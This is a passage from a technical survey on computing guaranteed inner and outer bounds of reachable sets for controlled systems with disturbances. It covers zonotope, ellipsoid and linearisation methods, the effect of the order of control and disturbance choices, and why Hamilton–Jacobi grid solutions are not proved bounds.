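*Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) uses these ellipsoids to find states from which a controller can keep the system safe for a given time. The algorithm first shrinks the safe set by the greatest distance the system can travel in one time step, so that the state cannot leave the safe set and return between checks. Then, at each step backwards in time, it finds an ellipsoid of states that the controller can steer into the current set, intersects it with the shrunken safe set, and keeps the largest ellipsoid that fits in the intersection. It repeats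 this for every chosen direction and takes the union of the results. Grid methods become impractical above three or four state variables, but the paper applies its algorithm to a seven-variable anaesthesia safety problem.

### Zonotopes and constant inputs

Adding two zonotopes only means listing all their line segments together, and a linear map of a zonotope is also a zonotope. The remaining difficulty is $R_u$, the effect of inputs that vary in time. Girard, Le Guernic and Maler dealt with it in 2006 by allowing the input to change only at the start of each time step. An input that stays constant for a step is one of the allowed inputs, so every state it reaches is reachable. Over one step of length $\tau$, the constant inputs reach the set

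$$\left(\int_0^{\tau} e^{sA}\,ds\right) U,$$

which is a linear image of $U$ and therefore a zonotope if $U$ is one.

*Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs* (Serry and Liu, 2021) gives an example that shows how much this loses. The system can be read as a cart that starts at rest on a moving belt. The motor accelerates the cart at a rate between 0 and 1, and the belt adds between 0 and 1 to its speed. After one second the cart's own speed $v$ lies between 0 and 1, and its position lies between $v^2/2$ and $v - v^2/2 + 1$. For a given $v$, the cart gets furthest by accelerating early and least far by accelerating late. Constant acceleration rules out both, so the position is $v/2$ plus whatever the belt contributes. The resulting parallelogram has an area of 1, while the true set has an area of 7/6, so the inner bound covers 86% of it. The share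 rises to 96% if the inputs may change once, after half a second, and to over 99% with five steps.

In *Convergent Under-Approximations of Reachable Sets and Tubes for Linear Uncertain Systems*, Serry (2020) proves that inner bounds built from constant inputs converge to the exact reachable set in Hausdorff distance. The proof assumes that software can compute the matrix exponential exactly, which is generally impossible.

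Serry and Liu remove this assumption by cutting off the series for the exponential after a few terms and shrinking each set to make up for the error. For $\dot{x} = -x$ with initial set $[-1,1]$ and a step of 0.1, the first three terms give a half-width of $1 - 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.905$. The true value is 0.904837, so 0.905 is too large for an inner bound. Their formula multiplies the half-width by 0.999811, which gives 0.904829.

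The factor depends on both the shape of the set and the error. A set that is long in one direction and very thin in another has little room for error across its narrow side, so the software needs many more terms. Serry and Liu found that random systems with many variables often produce such sets, and they scaled the matrices in their largest tests to avoid them. Their theory also requires an input that can push the state in every direction. Without the belt, the cart would meet this requirement only if one added a small disturbance to its position.

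With suitable settings, the distance between Serry and Liu's inner bound and the exact set is at most a constant times the step length. Computing the bound for 100 steps took less than 0.25 seconds with up to 50 state variables and less than 7 seconds with 200. In tests without inputs on systems with up to ten variables, their inner bounds had slightly larger volumes than those from Kochdumper and Althoff's boundary method and took far less time to compute.

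The number of segments in the zonotope grows with every step. To limit this growth, software can replace two segments $g_1$ and $g_2$ with the single segment $g_1 + g_2$ or $g_1 - g_2$. This replaces a parallelogram with one of its diagonals, so the new zonotope lies inside the old one. In a five-variable example, Serry and Liu kept at most ten segments. The reduced sets were almost the same as the full ones for the first few steps but became noticeably smaller later.

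### Backward sets and disturbances

So far every input has helped to reach more states. To find the states from which a controller can reach a target despite a disturbance, the calculation must add the effect of one input and subtract the effect of the other. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, study systems that move in steps,

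$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Ew_k,$$

where the controller chooses $u_k$ from $U$ and the disturbance $w_k$ is any element of $W$. If $X_k$ is the set of states from which the controller can reach the target in exactly $k$ steps, then

$$X_{k+1} = A^{-1}\bigl((X_k \ominus EW) \oplus (-BU)\bigr).$$

The Minkowski difference $\ominus$ keeps the points of $X_k$ that stay in $X_k$ whatever the disturbance adds. The sum then includes all the states that the control can bring to one of these points, and $A^{-1}$ undoes the system's own motion. For $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$ with target $[-1,1]$, control up to 0.5 and disturbance up to 0.2, the first step gives $[-0.8,0.8]$ after the difference and $[-1.3,1.3]$ after the sum. (This formula lets the disturbance respond to the control; the next section covers other orders.)

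The difference of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope. Yang and Ozay therefore enclose the disturbance set in a zonotope whose segments are shortened copies $\alpha_i g_i$ of the segments $g_i$ of $X_k$. The difference is then a zonotope with segments $(1-\alpha_i)g_i$, and a linear program finds suitable values of $\alpha_i$. Because the enclosure contains the disturbance set, subtracting it gives an inner bound on the exact difference.

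The same method gives an outer bound if the software subtracts a zonotope that fits *inside* the disturbance set, because this removes too little. For example, let $X_k$ be the square $[-1,1]^2$, and let the disturbance set be a diamond with corners 0.2 from the centre along each axis. The smallest square enclosing the diamond has a half-width of 0.2, and the largest square inside it has a half-width of 0.1. Subtracting these squares from $X_k$ gives an inner bound with a half-width of 0.8 and an outer bound with a half-width of 0.9. The true half-width is 0.8, so the inner bound is exact here, but the gap alone proves only that its half-width is at most 0.1 too small. Yang and Ozay propose this gap as a measure of how conservative the inner bound is, but don't report it for their experiments.

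One test used two linear aircraft models, each with six state variables. A standard tool that computes the difference exactly got stuck at the third step, while the inner-bound method continued beyond step 39, where it began to merge segments. In another test with ten variables, a controller based on the inner bounds steered the system into a small target box in 50 steps under random disturbances. The method needs a lot of computation when the disturbance set has many corners. For example, a box in ten dimensions has 1,024.

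Differences also cause problems for ellipsoids. *Ellipsoidal Calculus* gives a formula for ellipsoids that lie inside a difference and touch its boundary, but the formula does not work in every direction. For example, subtracting a disc of radius 1 from an ellipse with half-axes 5 and 1.5 leaves a shape with a sharp point at each end, and no ellipse inside that shape can touch either point.

### Subtracting the linearisation error

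For nonlinear systems, the usual way to compute an outer bound is to replace the equation by a linear one for a short time, enclose the error and add it. Wetzlinger and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the Minkowski difference, use the same calculation to get an inner bound by subtracting the error. They consider systems without inputs. In each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a point $x^*$ near where the centre of the current set will be halfway through the step, and replace $f(x)$ by the linear formula $f(x^*) + A(x - x^*)$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives at $x^*$.
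2. Compute the set $R_{\text{lin}}$ that this linear system reaches at the end of the step.
3. Bound the difference between $f$ and the linear formula over all states that the system may visit during the step.
4. Compute the set $E$ of all the shifts that this difference can cause by the end of the step.
5. Take $R_{\text{lin}} \ominus E$ as the inner bound and start the next step from it.

The third step is circular because the visited states depend on the error. The algorithm therefore starts with a trial error bound and checks whether the error over the resulting states stays within it. If it doesn't, the algorithm enlarges the bound and tries again.

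For $\dot{x} = x^2$ with initial set $[0.9, 1.1]$ and a step of 0.1, linearising around $x^* = 1.05$ gives the interval $[0.988, 1.234]$. The linearisation differs from $x^2$ by $(x-1.05)^2$, which is at most 0.036 on the states visited and shifts the final state by at most 0.004. Moving the endpoints inward by 0.004 gives the inner bound $[0.992, 1.230]$, and moving them outward by the same amount gives the outer bound $[0.984, 1.238]$. The exact reachable set is $[0.989, 1.236]$.

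It is not obvious that subtracting the error is correct. Each state $a$ in $R_{\text{lin}}$ really ends at $a + \varphi(a)$, where the shift $\varphi(a)$ lies in $E$ but is otherwise unknown. The proof must show that every point $x$ in $R_{\text{lin}} \ominus E$ equals $a + \varphi(a)$ for some $a$. Suppose first that $E$ is symmetric about zero, and consider the map

$$a \mapsto x - \varphi(a).$$

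By symmetry $-\varphi(a)$ is also in $E$, so $x - \varphi(a)$ lies in $R_{\text{lin}}$ by the definition of the difference. The map $a \mapsto x - \varphi(a)$ is therefore a continuous map from $R_{\text{lin}}$ into itself. Since $R_{\text{lin}}$ is convex, closed and bounded, the map has a fixed point $a^*$ by Brouwer's theorem, and so $x = a^* + \varphi(a^*)$, as required. If $E$ is symmetric about another point $c$, the inner bound must be shifted by $2c$.

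The proof fails if the shift is discontinuous. Wetzlinger and colleagues give an example in which $R_{\text{lin}}$ and $E$ are both $[-1,1]$, so their difference contains only 0. If $\varphi(a)$ is −1 for negative $a$ and 1 otherwise, the sums $a + \varphi(a)$ fill $[-2,-1)$ and $[1,2]$ but never equal 0. Differential equations with a locally Lipschitz right-hand side avoid this problem because the final state depends continuously on the initial state.

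Wetzlinger and colleagues also give a formula for the reachable tube over a whole time step. It trims the sets at the start and end of the step, then takes the smallest convex set containing both, which can include unreachable states. Suppose a strip 2 units long and 0.01 wide turns about its centre by 0.1 radians. The trimming is only about 0.001, so the convex set contains a point 0.05 directly above the centre, but the strip reaches only about 0.005 directly above its centre during the turn. The results below use only the formula for single instants, which does not have this problem.

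### Speed and tightness

Each inner bound is a polytope. To subtract the error set, the algorithm moves every face inwards by the error set's extent in that direction, so the number of faces does not grow. The computation per step grows roughly as $n^{4.5}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The table compares the method with Kochdumper and Althoff's method and with Goubault and Putot's derivative-based method. To compute the score, the inner bound's width in each coordinate is divided by the width of a box around simulated end states, and the smallest ratio is taken.

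| System (state variables) | Time | Wetzlinger and colleagues | Kochdumper and Althoff | Goubault and Putot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine (2) | 4 | 0.78 in 3.9 s | 0.61 in 40 s | 0 in 16.4 s |
| Higgins–Selkov (2) | 3 | 0.85 in 2.5 s | 0.59 in 57 s | 0.81 in 10 s |
| Rössler (3) | 1.5 | 0.73 in 1.1 s | 0.71 in 32 s | 0.31 in 2.3 s |
| Lotka–Volterra (5) | 1 | 0.77 in 0.99 s | 0.82 in 238 s | 0.79 in 7.8 s |
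| Biological system (7) | 0.2 | 0.75 in 0.59 s | 0.88 in 82 s | 0.98 in 2.2 s |

The subtraction method was the fastest on all five systems, and its score was never below 0.73. It did not have the best score on the last two systems, whose second derivatives are constant, because the other methods use higher-order approximations that describe such systems very accurately. Goubault and Putot's scores are also easier to achieve because their method bounds each coordinate separately. The timings somewhat favour Wetzlinger and colleagues because their program uses the box shape of the initial sets, which made it three to four times faster on average.

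On the Rössler system, the inner bound from subtraction stayed non-empty much longer than the other two, but all three were empty from time 3 onwards. The subtraction method starts each step from the last inner bound, so once the bound is empty, it stays empty. The bounds are also convex, so they cannot match the shape of a reachable set that bends.

The 2024 paper's scores for Kochdumper and Althoff's method don't match those in their 2020 paper. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on the jet engine and rose from 0.32 to 0.82 on Lotka–Volterra, while the Rössler and biological scores fell by 0.02 or less. The change of reference set can't explain this, because moving from an outer bound to a box around simulated states should raise every score or leave it the same, and three of the four fell. For Lotka–Volterra, the 2020 paper lists four state variables and the 2024 paper five, so the systems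 may differ. Ren and colleagues' score for the method on the four-variable version was close to the 2020 score. Three of the running times are identical to the second, which is unusual for separate runs, so they may have been copied into the newer table.

Whether subtraction gives tighter bounds than Kochdumper and Althoff's method thus depends on which paper's scores one uses. The 2020 scores reverse the ranking on the jet engine and Lotka–Volterra systems. The speed difference, between 10 and 240 times, is too large to be in doubt.

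The subtraction method does not yet handle inputs, because every step would then need a Minkowski sum as well as a difference, and Minkowski sums of polytopes take a lot of computation. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar subtraction in reverse to choose how much uncertainty a model should include. It makes the uncertainty large enough that a given set remains after the linearisation error is subtracted, so the model provably can reach every state in that set.

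### Shrinking a set computed in advance

If a ship's rudder jams halfway, the crew needs to know quickly which headings the ship can still reach, and there may be no time to compute a new reachable set. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) starts from a reachable set computed for the undamaged system at the design stage, then bounds how far the damaged system must deviate from the undamaged one. Shrinking the old set by this distance gives an inner bound for the damaged system, and enlarging it gives an outer bound.

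The distance comes from a bound on how quickly two trajectories from the same initial state can separate. Suppose that, for every undamaged trajectory, the damaged system has one whose rate of change differs from it by at most $b$ plus $a$ times their current distance. Then after time $t$ the distance between them is at most

$$b\,t\,e^{at}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, this is about 0.16 after one second and 3.0 after four. An undamaged reachable set with a radius of 2 would give a useful inner bound after one second but none after four.

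A short argument shows that shrinking works when the damaged system's reachable set is convex. Let $\eta$ be the distance, and suppose that a point of the shrunken set lay outside the damaged system's reachable set. Moving a distance $\eta$ from this point, directly away from that reachable set, gives a point still in the undamaged set. This new point is more than $\eta$ from every state the damaged system can reach, which contradicts the bound.

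The argument fails without convexity, as it did for the horseshoe, so a proof for non-convex sets needs more than the distance bound, such as the continuity used in the fixed-point argument. El-Kebir and colleagues' previous method required convex sets. They present their new method as valid without convexity, and they tighten the result by bounding the deviation separately for each state variable. Their examples include the heading of a ship.

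The method needs little computation after the failure, even for systems with many variables, because engineers work out the deviation bound beforehand. To do so, they assume limits on how much control the failure removes and how much it changes the system's behaviour, so the method's accuracy depends on how well they anticipated the damage. More cautious limits make $b$ larger and the inner bound smaller.

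## How does the order of control and disturbance choices change an inner bound?

A controller that knows the disturbance before it acts can steer a system to its target from more states than one that must choose first. A gunner who knows the mass of each bullet can adjust the aim, but one who does not must find a single aim that works for every mass. In a formula, "for every disturbance" comes before "there is a control" if the controller knows the disturbance, and after it if the controller must choose first. An inner bound computed for a controller that knows the disturbance can be wrong for one that does not, because it may include states from which the second controller cannot reach the target.

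### Maximal, minimal and robust sets

Write $\varphi(t; x_0, u, w)$ for the state at time $t$ of a system that started at $x_0$ with control $u$ and disturbance $w$. Goubault and Putot, extending the terms of Mitchell, distinguish three forward reachable sets:

$$\text{maximal:}\quad \{z : \exists u\ \exists w\ \exists x_0,\ z = \varphi(t; x_0, u, w)\}$$

$$\text{minimal:}\quad \{z : \forall u\ \forall w\ \exists x_0,\ z = \varphi(t; x_0, u, w)\}$$

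$$\text{robust:}\quad \{z : \forall w\ \exists u\ \exists x_0,\ z = \varphi(t; x_0, u, w)\}$$

The maximal set is the ordinary reachable set. The minimal set contains the states that the system reaches from some initial state whatever the inputs are. The robust set contains the states that the system can reach under every disturbance, with a control and an initial state that may depend on the disturbance. The minimal set always lies inside the robust set, which lies inside the maximal set.

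For $\dot{x} = w$ with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and initial set $[-1,1]$, the maximal set after five seconds is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The minimal set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which the boundary method also gave for this system. If we add a control of at most 0.06 in magnitude, the robust set is $[-0.8, 0.8]$.

In an example by Goubault and Putot, a cannon fires a bullet whose mass is the disturbance, and the gunner chooses its initial speed and angle within limits. Their robust inner bound contains every height between 3 and 4 at every time from 0.75 to 1. So for any mass, the gunner can put the bullet at any one of these heights at any one of these times, but must know the mass before choosing the speed and angle.

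The stronger order requires one control and one initial state that work for every disturbance:

$$\{z : \exists u\ \exists x_0\ \forall w,\ z = \varphi(t; x_0, u, w)\}.$$

Below, a control *answers* the disturbance if it may depend on it, and *commits* if it may not.

### One step in both orders

Let the next state be $x + u + w$, with control $u$ in $[-3,3]$, disturbance $w$ in $[-2,2]$ and target $[-1,1]$. From which states $x$ can the controller reach the target?

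If the control is chosen after the disturbance $w$, it can bring $x + w$ into the target whenever $x + w$ lies between −4 and 4. This works for every disturbance only if $x$ lies in $[-2,2]$. For example, if $x = 2$ and $w = 2$, the control $-3$ leads to 1.

If the control is chosen before the disturbance, the next state can fall anywhere in an interval of width 4. The target is only 2 wide, so no starting state guarantees reaching it, even with a stronger control.

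With $G$ for the target, $U$ for the control set and $W$ for the disturbance set, the two calculations are

$$\text{answers:}\quad (G \oplus (-U)) \ominus W = [-4,4] \ominus [-2,2] = [-2,2],$$

$$\text{commits:}\quad (G \ominus W) \oplus (-U) = \varnothing.$$

With one variable and symmetric intervals, we only need to track half-widths. We start with the target's half-width and go through the choices from last to first, adding the half-width of each control and subtracting that of each disturbance. If the result ever falls below zero, the set is empty. With half-widths of 1 for the target, 3 for the control and 2 for the disturbance, choosing the control last gives $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$, but choosing the disturbance last gives an empty set because $1 - 2$ is negative.

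Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, prove the corresponding formulas for $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Ew$. They replace $U$ and $W$ with the sets of states that each input can reach from zero in time $t$, and multiply the result by $e^{-At}$. Their "AE" set contains the states from which, for every control, some disturbance leads into the target, which suits an unsafe target. Goubault and Putot also use "AE", but with the roles reversed, so that for every disturbance there exists a control.

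The order also affects how much computation is needed, because differences are easy to compute for sets described by their faces, and sums for sets described by line segments. If the control commits before the disturbance, software can compute the difference first, then convert the result to line segments for the sum. For this order, Wetzlinger and Althoff's inner and outer bounds converge to the exact set at any single time as the time step shrinks. In a pursuit game with four variables, computing their inner bound took 0.12 seconds, compared with 194 seconds for a Hamilton–Jacobi method on a grid with 35 points per variable.

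When the sum comes first, the software needs the faces of the sum, and nobody knows an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time. For an inner bound, Wetzlinger and Althoff therefore swap the operations, using the rule

$$(S_1 \ominus S_3) \oplus S_2 \subseteq (S_1 \oplus S_2) \ominus S_3.$$

This is correct but can lose a great deal. In the one-step example, the swap would replace $[-2,2]$ with the empty set.

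### Bounding a robust set with derivatives

Nonlinear systems rarely allow such exact formulas, but the mean-value method can bound their robust sets. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with the product $wu$, where the disturbance $w$ lies in $[3,5]$ and the control $u$ in $[1,3]$. We can think of $w$ as an amplifier's uncertain gain and $u$ as its input. For a given gain, the output can take any value from $w$ to $3w$. Only the values from 5 to 9 are available for every gain, so the robust set is $[5,9]$. The maximal set is $[3,15]$.

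In the mean-value formula, the control widens the interval and the disturbance narrows it:

- The inner half-width is the control's smallest slope times its radius, minus the disturbance's largest slope times its radius.
- The outer half-width is the control's largest slope times its radius, minus the disturbance's smallest slope times its radius.

The value at the centre is $4 \times 2 = 8$, and both radii are 1. The slope with respect to the control is $w$, which lies between 3 and 5, and the slope with respect to the disturbance is $u$, which lies between 1 and 3. The outer bound is $8 \pm (5 - 1)$, or $[4,12]$. The inner half-width is $3 - 3 = 0$, so the inner bound is the single point 8.

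The version of the theorem in Goubault and Putot's 2020 paper does better here, because it needs the disturbance's slope only at the middle value of the control. To see why, write

$$wu = 2w + w(u - 2).$$

The term $2w$ lies between 6 and 10. Whatever the gain, the control can give $w(u-2)$ any value from −3 to 3. Every number from 7 to 9 is within 3 of every number from 6 to 10, so the control can always reach any target from 7 to 9. The inner bound is now $[7,9]$, and the same theorem gives the outer bound $[5,11]$.

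For a differential equation, the software encloses the central trajectory and the sensitivities once, then obtains the maximal, minimal and robust bounds by changing which inputs add and which subtract. Goubault and Putot did this in 1.22 seconds for the hovering quadrotor with ten state variables, treating wind as the disturbance. The minimal inner bound was close to the maximal outer one, so the wind made little difference.

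When inputs vary over time, considering only controls that are constant during each time step still gives a valid inner bound, but considering only disturbances of a simple form can enlarge the robust set. In their car example, Goubault and Putot restrict a varying disturbance to one straight-line segment per time step, so their robust inner bound is not guaranteed to hold for disturbances of other shapes.

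### Tolerances when one control must work for every disturbance

If the control must be chosen before the disturbance is known, it is usually impossible to reach an exact point for every disturbance. For example, no single input gives the amplifier the same output for every gain. Goubault and Putot (2023) therefore allow a tolerance in space or time in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*.

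Suppose the amplifier's output may miss its target value $z$ by up to 2. An input $u$ then works for every gain if $5u - 2 \le z \le 3u + 2$. Such an input exists for every $z$ from 3 to 8, so the set grows from the empty set to $[3,8]$.

One example of a tolerance in time is a vehicle with a speed of 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.01. It starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and its steering hardly affects its position along the road. If the vehicle must arrive at exactly time 0.5, the disturbance spreads its position over a width of 0.01, so no particular point is guaranteed. If it may arrive at any time up to 0.5, it can reach every position from −0.1 to 0.595, because it covers 0.495 even at its slowest.

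When arrival can happen at any time during an interval, the order is a control, then every disturbance, then an arrival time that may depend on the disturbance. Wetzlinger and Althoff's inner bound for this case is a union of sets for single instants, so it misses states where the arrival time has to depend on the disturbance. Shorter time steps do not remove this loss. Goubault and Putot extend the mean-value method to any number of alternations between choices and disturbances.

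Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, work backwards to find the starting states that satisfy a quantified constraint. Their algorithm divides a region of possible starting states into boxes and uses mean-value bounds to try to prove that each box lies inside or outside the solution set. If neither proof succeeds, it halves the box and tries again, until the boxes are too small to be worth splitting. The boxes proved to be inside form an inner bound, and adding the undecided ones gives an outer bound.

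They ask from which starting positions the vehicle reaches a position between 0.49 and 1 within half a second. They correctly find that every start between 0.05 and 0.1 works. They wrongly conclude that no start between −0.1 and 0 works, although a vehicle that starts at 0 always gets to at least 0.495. The error arises because they add the target interval where they should subtract it. The corrected test leaves the interval from −0.1 to 0 undecided. The exact set of starts that work is −0.005 to 0.1.

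The algorithm can also split the input ranges to tighten the slope bounds, but splitting the control's range partly commits the control before the disturbance is known. For example, for every disturbance $x$ in $[-1,1]$, some control $y$ in $[-1,1]$ satisfies $x + y = 0$. Neither $[-1,0]$ nor $[0,1]$ contains a suitable $y$ for every $x$. Requiring one piece of the control's range to work for all disturbances therefore gives a valid but possibly smaller inner bound.

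### Feedback falls between the two orders

Most controllers use a *feedback policy*, a rule that chooses the control from what the controller has observed so far. A committed control is a policy that ignores the observations, so every state that works with a committed control also works with feedback. A controller that knew the whole disturbance in advance could apply whatever control the policy would have produced, so every state that works with feedback also works when the control is chosen after the disturbance.

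Now let the one-step example run for one second as $\dot{x} = u + w$, with the same sets. A control chosen in advance for the whole second cannot guarantee reaching the target from any state. Suppose the controller measures the state once, halfway through, and chooses again. From $x = 2$ it applies $-3$ for half a second, which brings the state to between −0.5 and 1.5. It then chooses the control that would bring the measured state to 0. The remaining disturbance can move the state by at most 1, so the state ends in the target. One measurement enlarges the set of starting states from the empty set to $[-2,2]$, which is as large as it would be if the controller knew the disturbance in advance.

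Feedback does not always help this much. If the control could act only in the first half-second and the disturbance only in the second, with the same total effects, the controller would have to act before it could measure the disturbance. The feedback set would then be empty, although a controller that knew the disturbance in advance would still succeed from $[-2,2]$.

*On Reachability Under Uncertainty* (Kurzhanski and Varaiya, 2002) studies linear systems whose controller receives measurements at separate times. As the number of measurements grows, the reachable sets for both orders of control and disturbance choices approach the feedback set.

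An inner bound for controls chosen before the disturbance is known is also an inner bound for feedback, but an inner bound for controls chosen after the disturbance is known may include states where feedback fails. The exact set for controls chosen after the disturbance is known is an outer bound on the feedback set.

The inclusions are reversed for doomed states, because a state may be doomed under every fixed plan and still be safe with feedback. If everything outside $[-1,1]$ is unsafe at the end of the second, every starting state in the example is doomed when the control commits to a plan in advance, yet feedback saves those in $[-2,2]$. A shield can safely avoid an outer bound on the states doomed under every fixed plan, though this is perhaps too cautious. Being in an inner bound on the same set does not prove that a state is doomed with feedback.

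*Differential games* treat the control and the disturbance as opposing players and specify what information each player has. The usual definition gives the disturbance a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that turns the control signal into a disturbance signal. If two control signals agree up to some moment, the resulting disturbances must agree up to that moment too, so the disturbance can react to the control's present choice but not to its future ones. A state can then reach the goal if, for every disturbance strategy, there exists an input that drives the system there. The disturbance has a slight advantage even though the input is chosen after the strategy, because the strategy can react to whatever input is chosen. When the control and the disturbance enter the equation as separate terms, as in $\dot{x} = u + w$, this advantage makes no difference.

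### Which sets settle a safety question

The order of choices also explains Mitchell's results on forward and backward sets. The table gives these results in full for a system with one input, assuming that the sets are exact and that the single-instant sets are checked at every time up to the horizon.

| Set | Is the system safe for every input? (maximal sets) | Can some input keep it safe? (minimal sets) |
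|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | correct answer | no information |
| Forward reachable tube | correct answer | no information |
| Backward reachable sets | correct answer | can prove that no input works, but not that one does |
| Backward reachable tube | correct answer | correct answer |

The input that keeps the system safe may depend on the initial state, so the safety question fixes the initial state first. A forward minimal set does not answer that question because its definition fixes the final state first, then lets the input vary, and then allows the initial state to depend on the input.

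Mitchell shows the effect with the steering point from the earlier example. The point now starts in a region whose front edge is three units from an obstacle. The region and the obstacle share a centre line, and each is either 4 or 8 units tall. The forward minimal tube adds a triangle half as long as the region is tall, in front of the region. The backward minimal tube adds a triangle half as long as the obstacle is tall, in front of the obstacle.

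| Height of starting region | Height of obstacle | Can the point avoid the obstacle from every start? | Does the forward minimal tube meet the obstacle? | Does the backward minimal tube meet the starting region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | 4 | yes | yes (false alarm) | no |
| 4 | 8 | no | no (missed danger) | yes |
| 8 | 8 | no | yes | yes |

Goubault and Putot nevertheless use a forward minimal bound to argue that a car is safe. Their outer bound on the minimal tube stays below position 0.95, and they conclude that some controller settings keep the car below 0.95 from every initial state. The bound alone does not prove this, but the car starts below 0.95 and must pass through exactly 0.95 to exceed it. If that position is not in the minimal tube, some settings prevent every trajectory from reaching it. The argument works for a single threshold, and only if the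 bound covers the whole tube and not just the sets at separate instants. It would not work for an obstacle that the car could approach from several sides.

Backward sets are more widely valid but can be harder to compute accurately. If trajectories converge as time runs forwards, they separate as it runs backwards, and numerical errors grow with them. For $\dot{x} = -x$, an error grows about 22,000-fold over ten seconds of backward time. Mitchell estimates that for a model of a small electronic circuit, the factor could be $e^{1000}$ or more within a short simulation. Running a forward algorithm on the reversed equation doesn't help, because the growth comes from the set itself.

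### States that must reach a target and states that may

For a controller that follows a fixed rule, Akinwande and colleagues separate the states that must reach a target $G$, whatever the disturbance, from those that may reach it for some disturbance. If $\text{next}(x)$ is the set of states that can follow $x$ in one step, these two sets of predecessors are

$$\text{must}(G) = \{x : \text{next}(x) \subseteq G\}, \qquad \text{may}(G) = \{x : \text{next}(x) \cap G \ne \varnothing\}.$$

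If the controller is still free to choose, and some control puts every possible next state from a given state in the target, then committing to that control works from that state.

Suppose the controller's rule makes the next state $x/2 + w$, with $w$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the target is $[-1,1]$. The "must" set is $[-1,1]$ and the "may" set is $[-3,3]$. If the target is a goal, a verifier that uses the "may" set will wrongly certify that the system reaches it from 2.5. A disturbance of −0.5 does lead to 0.75, but a disturbance of 0.5 leads to 1.75, outside the goal.

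If the target is an obstacle, the "must" set gives the false guarantee. It does not contain the state 2.5, so a verifier relying on it would declare that state safe, although the disturbance −0.5 leads into the obstacle.

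## How do Hamilton–Jacobi methods bound a reachable set from both sides?

A Hamilton–Jacobi method computes a *value function*, which assigns a number to every state and time. The controller can reach the target from there despite the disturbance exactly when the number is zero or less. The value function solves a differential equation, which software usually solves on a grid of points. The result is often accurate, but its error can go in either direction, so it is not a proved bound. A function that satisfies the equation as an inequality lies wholly below or wholly above the true value function, so one from below gives an outer bound and one from above gives an inner bound.

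### The value function of a small game

The system from the last section is $\dot{x} = u + w$, with control $u$ in $[-3,3]$, disturbance $w$ in $[-2,2]$, target $[-1,1]$ and a horizon of one second. The score $l(x) = x^2 - 1$ is zero or less exactly on the target. The value $V(x,t)$ is the score at the end of the horizon if the system is in state $x$ at time $t$ and, from then on, the control minimizes that score while the disturbance maximizes it.

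The controller can push the state towards zero at speed 3 and the disturbance can push back at speed 2, so the state approaches zero at speed 1. Once it is there, the controller can hold it. This gives

$$V(x,t) = \bigl(\max\{|x| - (1-t),\ 0\}\bigr)^2 - 1.$$

At time 0, the value is zero or less for $x$ in $[-2,2]$, the set that feedback control achieved in the last section.

Most systems have no such formula, but their value functions still satisfy an equation. Consider a short time $h$. The value now must equal the value after $h$, if both sides choose well in between:

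$$V(x,t) = \min_u \max_w V\bigl(x + (u+w)h,\ t+h\bigr).$$

For small $h$, the right side is approximately $V(x,t)$ plus $h$ times the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory. Cancelling $V(x,t)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi equation* for this game:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_u \max_w\, (u+w)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad V(x,1) = x^2 - 1.$$

The best control contributes $-3|\partial V/\partial x|$ and the worst disturbance $+2|\partial V/\partial x|$, so here the equation reduces to $\partial V/\partial t = |\partial V/\partial x|$. For a general system $\dot{x} = f(x,u,w)$, the term $(u+w)\,\partial V/\partial x$ becomes the dot product of $f$ and the gradient of $V$. If the controller may reach the target at any time up to the horizon, the min-max term is replaced by zero whenever it is positive. If the target is unsafe, the controller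 tries to avoid it and the disturbance tries to drive the system into it. The states with $V \le 0$ are then those from which the disturbance can force the system into the target.

Value functions often have kinks, where their derivatives do not exist, and ignoring the kinks can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the final score in the game is 0 for every state, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The function that equals $|x| - (1-t)$ wherever this is negative, and 0 elsewhere, also has the right final values and satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks, but it equals −1 at $x = 0$ and $t = 0$. Mathematicians exclude such functions by adding a test at the kinks. The only function that passes is the *viscosity solution*, which is the true value function.

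### Why a grid solution is not a bound

A grid method starts from the final score and works backwards in small time steps, replacing derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. In the example, with points one unit apart and two steps of half a second, the simplest scheme gives 0.5 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 0, and −0.75 at $x = 1$. Interpolating between them puts the edge of the set at 1.6 instead of 2. A single step of one second happens to give exactly 2. If the score curved downwards instead of upwards, the same scheme would make the set too large.

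If the target is an obstacle, an error that makes the computed set too small is dangerous. Suppose the obstacle is the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$, with score $|x| - 0.1$, and the two nearest grid points are at −0.15 and 0.15. The score is 0.05 at both points, so the interpolated score is positive everywhere between them and the obstacle disappears.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, found the same kind of error in practice. They ran an existing grid toolbox on two collision-avoidance problems, and a grid spacing of 0.3 missed states that a spacing of 0.03 marked as unsafe. Refining the grid reduces the error, but the user cannot tell from the output when the grid is fine enough. Jones and Peet, in *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds*, note more generally that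 discretisation methods cannot guarantee that their result lies above or below the true value function.

### Replacing the equation with an inequality

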